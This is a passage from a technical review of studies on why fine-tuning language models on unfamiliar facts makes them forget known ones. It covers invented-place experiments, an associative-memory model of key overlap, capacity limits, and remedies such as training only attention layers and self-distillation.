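| Second training set | Random pairs still recalled | PopQA facts still recalled | TriviaQA facts still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 2.1% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| EntityQuestions | 17.4% | 57.8% | 40.5% |
| WebQA | 33.8% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
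| GSM8K | 24.4% | 19.0% | 9.4% |

The random pairs survived training on real-world facts worse than the PopQA and TriviaQA facts did, but they should have survived better if resemblance between names were all that mattered. The mathematics problems also damaged the trivia more than WebQA did, although WebQA is much closer to the trivia in content.

The most likely reply is that the random pairs were fragile because the model had only just learned them. Milan appears in many contexts in pretraining data, but the model saw each random pair only during a short burst of training, so a small disturbance could be enough to make it forget the pair. Results for a second model, Mistral-7B, fit this explanation. After training on real-world facts, it kept 83% of the PopQA and TriviaQA facts on average, but only 15% of the random pairs.

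Chen and colleagues also trained on the second dataset until the model had practically memorised it, to provoke as much forgetting as possible. They warn that their datasets differ in many ways besides content. For instance, a model trained on mathematics may write out a worked solution where the test expects only the answer, and exact matching would count that as forgetting.

Even so, low overlap doesn't guarantee safety. Kaplan and colleagues' result applies to facts the model knew very well. An experimenter could separate fragility from overlap by teaching a model identifier facts until their margins matched those of facts about famous cities, then training it on name-like places and comparing the losses.

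### From invented places to real facts

The experiment covers one relation in one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues chose a single relation so that only the name would vary. But names are unusually informative in the relation between places and countries. Many Italian towns sound Italian, so pretraining rewards a model for giving similar answers to similar names. A company's name reveals much less about its founder, so similar company names may interfere less.

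Kaplan and colleagues found that the two larger models they tested also forgot known facts when they learned real unknown ones, but nobody has repeated the invented-name experiment on those models. It would be worth repeating on a model of at least 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a relation such as founders.

Gekhman and colleagues also decided against using invented facts in their own experiment because these might behave differently from real ones. They point out that most new facts are about an entity the model has already learned something about. For example, a model may have learned that Barack Obama exists but not where he was born. Facts about invented entities leave out this case, while a false fact about a real person may contradict something the model has already learned, which makes it a correction rather than an addition.

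Random countries are also unrealistic, because a real village with an Italian-sounding name is usually in Italy, and learning about it should not damage what the model knows about Milan. However, the available figures suggest that the invented places do not exaggerate the damage. In the same model, 8,000 real Unknown facts lowered held-out accuracy by about 15 points from its peak, compared with 10.3 points for 10,000 name-like facts. The comparison is rough because the real facts came from four relations. Real Unknown facts plausibly conflict with the model's expectations too, since SliCK selects facts that the model gets wrong.

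So the effect probably occurs with real data too, not only with invented places. The best test of whether overlap is also the main cause of forgetting with real data would use real unknown facts about different kinds of thing. One model would learn the countries of unfamiliar towns, and another the countries of origin of unfamiliar films and songs. Both would then answer questions about towns, films and songs that they had answered reliably before training. EntityQuestions contains both relations, but only about 8% of its location questions were Unknown to Qwen, so the experimenter would need to collect more towns.

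If interference is the main cause, training on new towns should mostly damage known facts about towns, and training on new films and songs should mostly damage known facts about films and songs. The experiment tests both directions because one kind of fact might be more disruptive than the other. A general habit of guessing would damage both kinds about equally. A habit of guessing only about towns could produce the same pattern as interference, but we wouldn't expect it to leave facts about the known towns least like the new ones intact, or to make the model place the other known towns in the countries of the new towns they most resemble.

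## A mathematical model of why overlap causes forgetting

The experiments with invented places show that forgetting increases with overlap, but they don't show why. Kaplan and colleagues explain the increase with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model that stores pairs of items and returns the second when given the first. Each pair consists of an entity's key and an answer, such as Milan's key and Italy. The central assumption is that new facts go into the same memory as old ones.

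### Storing facts in one matrix

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied the version that Kaplan and colleagues use. Each entity $x$ has a key $k_x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. Each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$ of the same length, which the model uses to score that answer. The store is the matrix

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top},$$

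where $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. Each term in the sum is a $d\times d$ table that multiplies every number in the answer vector by every number in the key. The memory simply adds the tables together, a method that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972.

To look up an entity, the memory multiplies $W$ by the entity's key and compares the result with each answer vector:

$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}Wk_x=\sum_{x'}(u_y\cdot u_{f(x')})\,(k_{x'}\cdot k_x).$$

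The model outputs the answer with the highest score. If all the vectors have length 1, $k_{x'}\cdot k_x$ is the cosine similarity of the two keys. The entity's own term adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, and every other stored fact adds crosstalk in proportion to the overlap between its key and $k_x$. Keys that were all perpendicular to each other would cause no crosstalk, but a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them.

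Nichani and colleagues proved that a memory can hold far more than $d$ facts if some crosstalk is acceptable. When the vectors are random and each fact has a different answer, the crosstalk mostly cancels, so the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to $d^2$, the number of parameters in the matrix. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way in either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer. When they trained small transformers on invented facts, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the parameter count.

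Kaplan and colleagues use $W$ to describe the overall relation between the network's keys and its answers. This does not imply that a model like Qwen contains one matrix that holds all its facts.

### What one new fact does to an old one

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model that entity $x_j$ has the answer $a_j$. With the usual training loss, $-\log p_{a_j}$, the update follows in three steps:

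1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of answer $y$ is $p_y(x_j)-\mathbf{1}[y=a_j]$, where the last term is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others.
2. Because $s_y=u_y^{\top}Wk_{x_j}$, the derivative with respect to the matrix is $\sum_y(p_y(x_j)-\mathbf{1}[y=a_j])\,u_yk_{x_j}^{\top}$. This equals $(\bar u_j-u_{a_j})k_{x_j}^{\top}$, where $\bar u_j=\sum_y p_y(x_j)u_y$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions.
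3. Gradient descent moves the matrix the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta W_j=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top}.$$

The update therefore has the same form as a stored fact. It adds the new answer at the new key and subtracts the model's existing prediction there.

The same update changes the scores for an old entity $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y(x_h)=u_y^{\top}\Delta W_jk_{x_h}=\underbrace{\eta\,u_y\cdot(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)}_{\text{answer term}}\times\underbrace{k_{x_j}\cdot k_{x_h}}_{\text{overlap }\rho_{jh}}.$$

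The old entity appears in the formula only through the overlap between its key and the new entity's key. A gradient step on Bergadena shifts the model's prediction for every stored place towards Greece, most strongly for places whose keys are most like Bergadena's.

The answer term also explains why training on well-known facts does little harm and why the damage from new facts stops once the model has learned them. As the probability of the training answer approaches 1, $\bar u_j$ approaches $u_{a_j}$ and the update shrinks to zero.

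### A worked example with two places

Suppose a two-dimensional memory holds only the fact that Milan is in Italy. The two possible answers, Italy and Greece, have perpendicular vectors. Milan's key is $(1, 0)$ and Bergadena's is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so their overlap is 0.8. The identifier Loc_fcfb46ee has the key $(0.1, 0.995)$, which overlaps with Milan's by only 0.1.

Before training, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece only because it resembles Milan, so the softmax gives Italy a probability of 69%. We then train the memory to answer Greece for Bergadena, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step lowers Bergadena's score for Italy by $0.5\times0.69\approx0.34$ and raises its score for Greece by the same amount. Milan's scores move 0.8 times as far, or about 0.28.

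The table gives the scores for Italy and Greece, in that order, over three steps. The last column comes from a separate run that trains the memory to return Greece for the identifier instead.

| Steps | Bergadena | Milan, after training on Bergadena | Milan, after training on the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.34 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.97, 0.03 |
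| 2 | 0.19, 0.61 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.01, 0.81 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.94, 0.06 |

After two steps the memory answers correctly for both Bergadena and Milan. But it gives Greece a probability of only 60% for Bergadena, so the loss is still well above zero. Training continues, and after the third step the memory wrongly answers Greece for Milan as well.

The memory has room for both facts. The two keys point in different directions, so some matrix gives Italy for Milan and Greece for Bergadena with arbitrarily large margins. Gradient descent doesn't find that matrix because Milan is missing from the training data, so the loss doesn't penalise forgetting it.

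### Many new facts at once

In a real model one such push is tiny, but fine-tuning adds thousands. To work out their combined effect, Kaplan and colleagues treat the answer vectors as random directions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine similarity of zero and a typical one of about $1/\sqrt d$, positive or negative. Most pushes on a given score therefore have random signs, and they add up like the steps of a random walk, in which the variances accumulate. The variance of the total is at most a constant times $\eta^2S_h/d$, where

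$$S_h=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2$$

is the accumulated squared overlap between the old key and the $M$ new ones. For example, 10,000 new facts that each overlap with Milan by 0.1 give $S_h=100$. If they overlap by 0.5, $S_h$ is 2,500 and the typical disturbance is five times as large.

Fine-tuning also pushes the model systematically towards the new answers. Kaplan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this push stays bounded no matter how many facts the model learns.

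The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance lifts a competing answer above the stored one, so the outcome depends on the margin $m_h$ between them. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at the approximate law

$$P_{\text{forget}}(h)\approx g\!\left(\frac{\eta}{m_h}\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. Forgetting therefore rises with the learning rate times the square root of $S_h/d$, relative to the margin. They leave the shape of $g$ open and use the law only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting than others.

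### What the model explains

With 10,000 facts of each kind, the law correctly ranks the four kinds of invented name by how much forgetting they cause. Squaring the average cosine similarities and multiplying by 10,000 gives a rough $S_h$ of 2,000 for identifiers, 3,400 and 4,100 for the two intermediate kinds, and 5,000 for name-like entities. The square root of $S_h$ rises only 1.6-fold from identifiers to name-like entities, while forgetting rises almost fivefold. A steep $g$ could explain the difference, but much of the fit then depends on a function that nobody has measured.

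The margin explains why MaybeKnown facts are more fragile than HighlyKnown ones. If the model answers correctly under some prompts and wrongly under others, the margin must be negative for some prompts and is probably small for the rest. WeaklyKnown facts have a negative margin under every prompt used in SliCK, because the most probable answer is always wrong. The law doesn't apply to them, and a random push might help the right answer as easily as hurt it. This fits the finding that training on a mixture of known and new facts hardly changed accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts. But this reasoning doesn't explain why training on HighlyKnown facts alone reduced that accuracy by two thirds or more, since such training should cause very small updates.

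The model also fits the finding that the kind of answer made little difference. In the model, the new answer determines which competitor gains but not which old facts are exposed, since that depends on the overlap. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because assuming random answer vectors treats countries and random codes alike from the start. Real country names probably have similar vectors, and the derivation ignores any effect of that similarity.

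### When is such a memory full?

The same crosstalk also limits how many facts the memory can store. For random keys, each squared overlap is about $1/d$, so with $n$ facts, $S\approx n/d$ for each fact. The typical crosstalk in a wrong answer's score is then $\sqrt{S/d}\approx\sqrt n/d$. The correct answer scores about 1, so the memory works well while $\sqrt n$ is much smaller than $d$.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out exactly where it stops working. The correct answer has to beat the strongest of about $n$ competitors, and the largest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical size. Setting this equal to 1 gives

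$$\frac{\sqrt{2n\ln n}}{d}=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d^2=2n\ln n.$$

They proved that, for large random memories, no matrix can retrieve every fact beyond this limit. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently predicted the same limit using methods from statistical physics. A memory with $d=1{,}000$ has a million parameters, so the formula gives a limit of about 46,500 facts, although memories of this size hold somewhat more in practice. Choosing one answer out of $n$ takes $\log_2n$ bits, so the limit is 0.72 bits per parameter, about a third of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured in transformers.

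In this model, interference therefore limits capacity. A memory is full when the accumulated overlap is too large for the correct answers to keep positive margins under any setting of the weights, and after that the model can't learn a new fact without losing an old one.

But interference can also destroy facts in a memory that is far from full, as it did with Milan. Simply adding facts together uses the matrix inefficiently. Barnfield and colleagues proved that addition works when $d^2$ is more than $8n\ln n$, which allows only about a quarter as many facts as the best matrix can hold. In simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, trained matrices stored substantially more facts than simple addition did. They found that the best matrix raises each correct score just above its strongest competitor, whereas addition leaves some correct scores needlessly high and others too low.

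Similar keys don't necessarily reduce the limit either. Giorlandino and colleagues show that correlations between the dimensions of randomly drawn keys leave it unchanged, as long as the keys still vary in all $d$ dimensions, because the matrix can compensate for the correlations. This requires training that takes all the facts into account. Fine-tuning on new facts alone only adds updates to the old matrix, so the overlap between new and old keys matters a lot.

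### Which assumptions do the experiments break?

Kaplan and colleagues state most of the model's idealisations openly, and several don't hold in their own experiments.

| Assumption | What happened in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Keys stay fixed | The keys of held-out places moved, and they moved about twice as far with name-like entities as with identifiers |
| Every new fact has its own answer, and none of these is the answer to an old question | About 200 countries served as answers, each of them about 5,000 times in the largest runs, and Italy was one of them |
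| Each new fact adds one small update, calculated from the model's predictions before training | At 16 examples per step, one pass through a million facts takes more than 60,000 steps, and each step changes the predictions |
| The disturbance follows a normal distribution | Kaplan and colleagues call this step heuristic and did not test it |
| The upper bound on the variance behaves like the variance itself | The true variance can be far below the bound |

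Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity of a linear memory, which is a single matrix, can fall from roughly $d^2$ to as little as $d$ when facts share answers. Qwen 2.5-1.5B has keys of about 1,500 numbers. To choose among 200 countries, a linear memory needs one list of 1,500 numbers per country, or 300,000 in all. Recording the countries of a million invented places takes 7.6 million bits, or about 25 bits for each of those 300,000 numbers, which is far more than such a memory can hold. Yet Qwen learned all million facts, so its memory must be more complex than the linear one in the mathematical model.

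Kaplan and colleagues partly deal with this by spreading the store over several layers, each with its own keys, though the bound on the disturbance still rises with the squared overlap in each layer. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, extends the idea to nonlinear models, where the relevant overlap is between the gradients of the outputs rather than between the keys. It proves that if the gradients for the training examples overlap enough with those for other inputs, fine-tuning must change the outputs for those inputs too, even when the parameters move very little. In small synthetic networks, gradient overlap predicted the damage and the distance between inputs did not. The theorem covers squared-error training on a few examples and becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, so it supports the general principle but gives little information about fine-tuning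 on a million facts.

The law treats training as a single small update, which affects what it predicts about learning rates. It predicts that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting when the number of steps is fixed. But in the two-place example, halving the learning rate would roughly double the number of steps needed to learn the fact about Bergadena. Milan's margin always falls by 0.8 times the amount by which Greece gains on Italy for Bergadena, so the final damage would be much the same. The law therefore doesn't explain why Marek and colleagues found that smaller steps reduced forgetting in models that learned the new material equally well.

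### A check against the measured overlaps

Kaplan and colleagues did not calculate $S_h$ for their experiments, but their published averages are enough for a rough check. The average cosine similarity between identifiers and real cities in the last layer was 0.45. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so for a typical city a million identifier facts give

$$S_h\ge 0.45^2\times1{,}000{,}000\approx200{,}000.$$

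No cosine similarity exceeds 1, so 10,000 name-like facts give $S_h\le10{,}000$. The million identifier facts should therefore cause at least 4.5 times as much disturbance as the name-like facts. But they caused about 4 points of forgetting, while the 10,000 name-like facts caused about 10.

The other parts of the law can't explain the gap. The model, the learning rate and the kind of held-out question were the same in both runs. The answer term is larger when the model starts with a confident wrong guess, as it may for name-like entities, but only by a factor of about 1.4. Repeated answers widen the gap, because they loosen the bound and each country occurs a hundred times as often in the larger run.

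Kaplan and colleagues point out that their prediction doesn't depend on the layer where they measure the keys, since only the ranking of the overlaps matters. That is true when every condition has the same number of facts. Comparing a million facts of one kind with 10,000 of another requires the actual sizes of the overlaps, and the law predicts the wrong order when it uses raw cosine similarities.

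### Overlap that all the keys share

The likeliest explanation is that most of the 0.45 comes from the component that hidden representations share, and that the effects of this component cancel out. Before Kaplan and colleagues simplify the disturbance into a bound, it depends on the net pull of each country $y$ on the old entity:

$$D_y(h)=\sum_j\bigl(\mathbf 1[a_j=y]-p_y(x_j)\bigr)\,\rho_{jh}.$$

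Suppose every new key overlaps with Milan's by the same amount $c$. Then $D_y(h)$ is $c$ times the difference between the number of new places in country $y$ and the number the model's predictions imply. With a million places spread evenly over 200 countries, 5,000 are in Greece. If the model also gives every country equal probability, the 5,000 Greek places pull Milan towards Greece with a total weight of $5{,}000\times0.995=4{,}975$, and the other 995,000 push it away with a total of $995{,}000\times0.005=4{,}975$. These cancel whatever the value of $c$. The bound doesn't account for this cancellation because it squares each overlap before adding them up.

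Kaplan and colleagues met one of the two conditions for cancellation by balancing the countries. The other condition, that the model's guesses match the frequencies of the answers, is probably met early in training. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer first learns which answers go with a type of question, regardless of the entity, and learns the individual facts later. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explicitly modelled keys with a shared component and also found that the shared push largely cancels when the new answers cover the whole range of possible answers.

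The familiar places in the training data should also help limit forgetting. They share the common component, so a change that made the model wrong about all places would raise the training loss, and later training steps would reverse it. This may be why identifier facts caused only 4 points of forgetting even when their answers were random codes, which the model would never have guessed at first.

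If the shared part cancels, then the sum that matters is

$$\tilde S_h=\sum_j(\rho_{jh}-\bar\rho_h)^2,$$

where $\bar\rho_h$ is the average overlap between $h$ and all the new places. What counts is how much the overlaps vary, so forgetting depends on whether Milan is much closer to some new places than to others. Name-like entities probably vary more, because each is built from pieces of particular real names, whereas all identifiers may be about equally far from Milan.

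The average overlaps, which rise from 0.45 to 0.71 across the four kinds of name, drop out of the corrected sum, so they no longer support the law directly. To support the law, the spread of the overlaps would have to rise in the same order, but Kaplan and colleagues report only averages.

For a million identifiers to do less damage than 10,000 name-like entities, the standard deviation of their overlaps with Milan would also have to be less than a tenth as large. Random directions in 1,500 dimensions have cosine similarities with a standard deviation of about 0.026. If identifiers differed from one another in random directions, the overlaps of name-like entities would need a standard deviation of more than 0.26, which is implausibly wide for values that average 0.71 and can't exceed 1. So identifiers would have to differ mainly in directions along which real cities hardly differ. That is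 possible, since random characters carry no information about places, and measuring the keys from before fine-tuning would show whether it is true.

A nonlinear store is another way to repair the law. Nichani and colleagues constructed a two-layer memory in which the crosstalk between two facts depends on their cosine similarity raised to a power, so moderate overlaps count for much less than high ones. If the power is six and every overlap equals the average, the sum of squares is about 70 for a million identifiers and about 160 for 10,000 name-like entities, which puts the two in the right order. With a fifth power, the two sums are almost equal. Average overlaps still matter under this repair, but nobody has measured what power, if any, describes a real language model.

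An experiment with unbalanced countries could help distinguish the two repairs. One model would learn a million identifier places spread evenly over 200 countries, and another would learn the same places with nine tenths of them assigned to ten countries. Neither training set would include familiar places, because they might correct a shared push. If identifiers are harmless because the answers are balanced, the second model should make more errors about places outside the ten countries, at least while it learns the new frequencies. If moderate overlaps have very little effect, both models should forget roughly the same amount.

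## What freezing layers and self-distillation reveal about the cause

Kaplan and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent the forgetting. One trains only some of the model's layers, and the other penalises the model for changing its output probabilities. Both work on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, so how they work is evidence about the cause of the forgetting. But a remedy can stop several kinds of damage at once, which limits how much its success reveals about the cause.

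### Training only some of the layers

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment on real Known and Unknown facts, but trained only one group of parameters at a time and froze the rest. Each attention layer in Qwen has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. (The key matrix is unrelated to the keys of entities.) Each feed-forward layer has three. The gate and up matrices detect patterns in the incoming representation, and the down matrix writes the result back.

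| Parameters trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on trained Known facts | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query only | 0.6% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Attention, value only | 0.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Attention, output only | 0.6% | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| Attention, key only | 0.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| All attention | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, down only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
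| Feed-forward, gate and up | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Everything, on Known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept the facts it already knew. With only the feed-forward layers trained, it learned and forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

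Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting rises steadily with the number of new facts learned, whichever parameters are trained. This holds for the parameter groups where the model learned at least 1% of the new facts. When only a single attention matrix was trained, the model always learned less than 1%, yet held-out accuracy varied by almost 3 points depending on the matrix. Held-out accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on the Known facts used in training, so the differences probably reflect how well the model learned the format.

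The table doesn't show that attention layers are safe to train, because the model learned so little there. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues say that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, but training just one attention matrix did. They suggest that the full set of attention weights can still take in enough new facts to cause forgetting. This is plausible, since Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer without feed-forward layers, and it both learned new facts and forgot old ones.

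Another proposed cause is weaker attention to a person's name. Dang and colleagues measured how much attention their model gave to the name as it began its answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. Learning new facts weakened this attention, and larger declines went with more wrong answers. But Qwen forgot just as much when only its feed-forward layers were trained, so the forgetting doesn't require any change to the attention weights. Weaker attention to the name could still contribute, because the feed-forward layers change the representations that later attention layers receive.

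### Practising answers without learning them

The attention-only run is also a good test of behaviour cloning. In every epoch, the model trained on 8,000 unknown answers, and about 99% of them were still unknown to it at the end. It therefore practised answering without knowledge for the whole run, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning that practice ends as the model learns the answers.

Held-out accuracy in this run finished at 93.1%, about the same as the peak in the ordinary run. If a general habit of guessing caused the forgetting, accuracy should have fallen at least as much as it did in ordinary fine-tuning. A habit could explain at most the gap of less than 3 points between this result and the 95.8% for training on Known facts alone, and incomplete learning of the format could account for that gap instead.

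A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the habit of guessing can form only in the feed-forward layers, so freezing them prevented it. One test would be to give the attention-only model a way to abstain and ask it about places that don't exist. If it guessed more often than before training but still placed Milan in Italy, it would have learned the habit without losing the fact.

### How self-distillation works

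Freezing layers is useful only when the model doesn't need the new facts. Self-distillation lets it learn them. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on Known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then continue training on the mixture of Known and Unknown facts with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)\right),$$

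where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training loss, $z^{\text{teacher}}$ and $z$ are the logits of the teacher and the model in training, and the KL term is averaged over tokens. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.5, which sharpens both sets of probabilities and so concentrates the penalty on likely tokens. Unlike the replay that Marek and colleagues used, the penalty applies to the fine-tuning questions themselves, so it needs no old text.

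When the teacher was a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning, the model learned new facts more slowly and had lower held-out accuracy than with any other teacher tested, perhaps because that copy had not learned the format. Copies from later than the first epoch protected old facts less well because they had already begun to forget them.

To see what the penalty does to one token, suppose that the teacher, asked where Bergadena is, gives Italy 60%, Spain 30% and Greece 10%. The training answer is Greece. With $\tau=1$, which makes the arithmetic simple, the loss for this question is lowest when the model gives each answer $y$ the probability

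$$q_y=\frac{\mathbf 1[y=\text{Greece}]+\lambda\,p_y}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p_y$ is the teacher's probability.

| Answer | Teacher | Aim of ordinary fine-tuning | Aim of self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Spain | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Greece | 10% | 100% | 55% |

With the actual temperature of 0.5, the last column would be about 30%, 9% and 61%. The model now answers Greece, so it counts as having learned the fact, but Italy is still its second most likely answer.

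In the associative memory of the previous section, this smaller change would protect the fact about Milan. Greece starts 1.8 behind Italy in Bergadena's scores, since $\ln(10/60)\approx-1.8$. Self-distillation ends with Greece 0.6 ahead, a change of 2.4. Ordinary fine-tuning that continues until Greece has 99%, with Italy still twice as likely as Spain, changes the gap by 6.8. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.8, Milan's margin falls by 1.9 under self-distillation and by 5.4 under ordinary fine-tuning. If that margin started at 3, the model would still place Milan correctly after self-distillation but not after ordinary fine-tuning.

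### Penalties on outputs and penalties on weights

Self-distillation might work simply by keeping the weights close to where they started. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues compared it with methods that restrict the weights directly:

- Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero.
- An $\ell_2$ penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ stands for the current parameters and $\theta_i$ for those of an earlier copy of the model.
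- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also penalises movement away from earlier parameters, but penalises it more for parameters that seem important to old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data, so they estimated importance from the Known training facts.
- LoRA trains only a small correction to the weights.

The table gives each method's best result on the mixture of real facts.

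| Method | Held-out accuracy at the end | Unknown facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation prevented about 13 of the 15 points of loss from the peak seen in ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the best weight-based method prevented about 5. Stronger weight penalties preserved more old facts but made the model learn fewer new ones. With one strong penalty, EWC kept held-out accuracy at 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the Unknown facts.

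Self-distillation also helped the model recall facts that it held less firmly. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts ended at about 58%, almost as high as after training on Known facts alone. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy stayed near 95%.

These results are good evidence that the direction in which the weights move matters more than the distance. They aren't conclusive, because Kaplan and colleagues matched the $\ell_2$ penalty to self-distillation by the size of its gradients, which doesn't guarantee that the weights moved equally far. The results agree with their associative memory model, in which the harm to an old fact depends on the overlap between keys, and a limit on total weight change doesn't take that overlap into account. But a habit of guessing would also change the model's outputs, so a penalty on output changes might well suppress it better than a penalty on weight changes.

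### Which tokens need protection?

Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues tested whether self-distillation has to constrain them all. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 10,000 name-like entities they used caused a drop of about 10 points. Restricting the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, which held 91% to 92% of its probability, reduced the drop to about 3 points, as the full penalty did. When the penalty covered 76 random tokens instead, the drop stayed at about 10 points.

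Kaplan and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that self-distillation works by preserving the order of plausible competing answers, but all the hypotheses predict the same result. When the model gets Milan's country wrong, it presumably names another country, whether the cause is interference or guessing. Random tokens are mostly irrelevant to the question, so constraining them could hardly help.

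A more informative control would train the model to give Greece 55% and spread the remaining 45% evenly over the other 199 or so countries. The model would be as confident about Bergadena as under self-distillation, but it would no longer learn the teacher's preference for Italy. Italy would get only about 0.2%, so Greece's logit would be 5.5 higher than Italy's, a slightly larger gap than in the example of ordinary fine-tuning. The interference explanation therefore predicts that this method would do little to protect what the model knows about Milan. If the method worked as well as self-distillation, the benefit would come from learning new facts less confidently.

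### A test on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on the Alpaca data. A larger model, Llama 3.3-70B, picked out the facts in the data and wrote the 229 test questions. After five epochs, accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, compared with 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The differences are only 13 and 15 questions. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning at its peak, in the third epoch, would have kept as many facts as either remedy. Neither remedy prevented the model from learning to follow instructions. At the fourth epoch, Llama 3.3-70B, used as a judge, picked the model's answers over reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. The rate before training was about 39%, and repeated runs differed by 1 or 2 percentage points.

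The test suggests that the remedies also work on realistic data. It can't identify the cause, because Kaplan and colleagues did not vary how closely the facts in the data resembled those in the test.

### The same remedies work on other kinds of damage

Kaplan and colleagues took their versions of both remedies from *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, in which Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) traced forgetting to a different cause. Zhu and colleagues trained models that take images as well as text on five skills in turn, such as counting objects and reading clocks. Training the whole language part of the main model raised scores on the skill being trained by an average of 31.8 points and lowered scores on eight other tests by 23.3. Training only its attention layers raised scores on the new skill by 24.9 points and lowered scores on the other tests by 0.6. The model still made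 most of the gain, so the remedy can't have worked merely by blocking new learning.

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting to a bias in the model's responses. After training on counting, a model might caption a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more probability the model gave to number words in captions, the worse it did on the other tests (rank correlation 0.84). Attention-only training and self-distillation both kept this bias low, so both can prevent a learned habit of answering in a certain way.

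Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) give a clear example of this in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned three chat models on 9,600 short answers containing new facts. The models began to give short answers to everything, and the typical response on a test of instruction-following shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, but scores hardly changed on a multiple-choice test graded from the model's probabilities. Shi and colleagues then penalised changes in output probabilities on different kinds of text.

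| Text on which the penalty applied | Gain on the new facts | Average loss on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
| The new answers themselves | 14.0 points | 20.6 points |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 points | 9.2 points |
| The original model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

The penalty mainly preserved behaviour in the contexts where it applied. Kaplan and colleagues applied theirs to questions of the same form as the held-out ones, so it might have preserved the held-out answers regardless of what would otherwise have changed them.

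That includes a shared shift, in which training moves the representations of many stored facts in the same direction. Palit and colleagues found that such a shift can favour the new answers for all old questions at once. A penalty that keeps output probabilities close to the teacher's should resist this too.

Other researchers link forgetting to how much a model's outputs change overall, without any role for similar entities. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a model before and after fine-tuning, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets. In one experiment with a small image classifier, the relationship was the same for reinforcement learning and supervised training. Later results are mixed. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation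 Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive for one collection of new knowledge and often negative for another, although each figure came from only six data points.

*MixSD* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that forgetting comes from training on answers to which the original model assigns low probability. The experiments with invented places are evidence against this as the main cause. Random codes must have been far less probable answers than real countries, yet they hardly increased forgetting, whereas the names of the places had a large effect. That effect is also unlikely to be explained by how much the outputs changed on the new questions, since the model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name.

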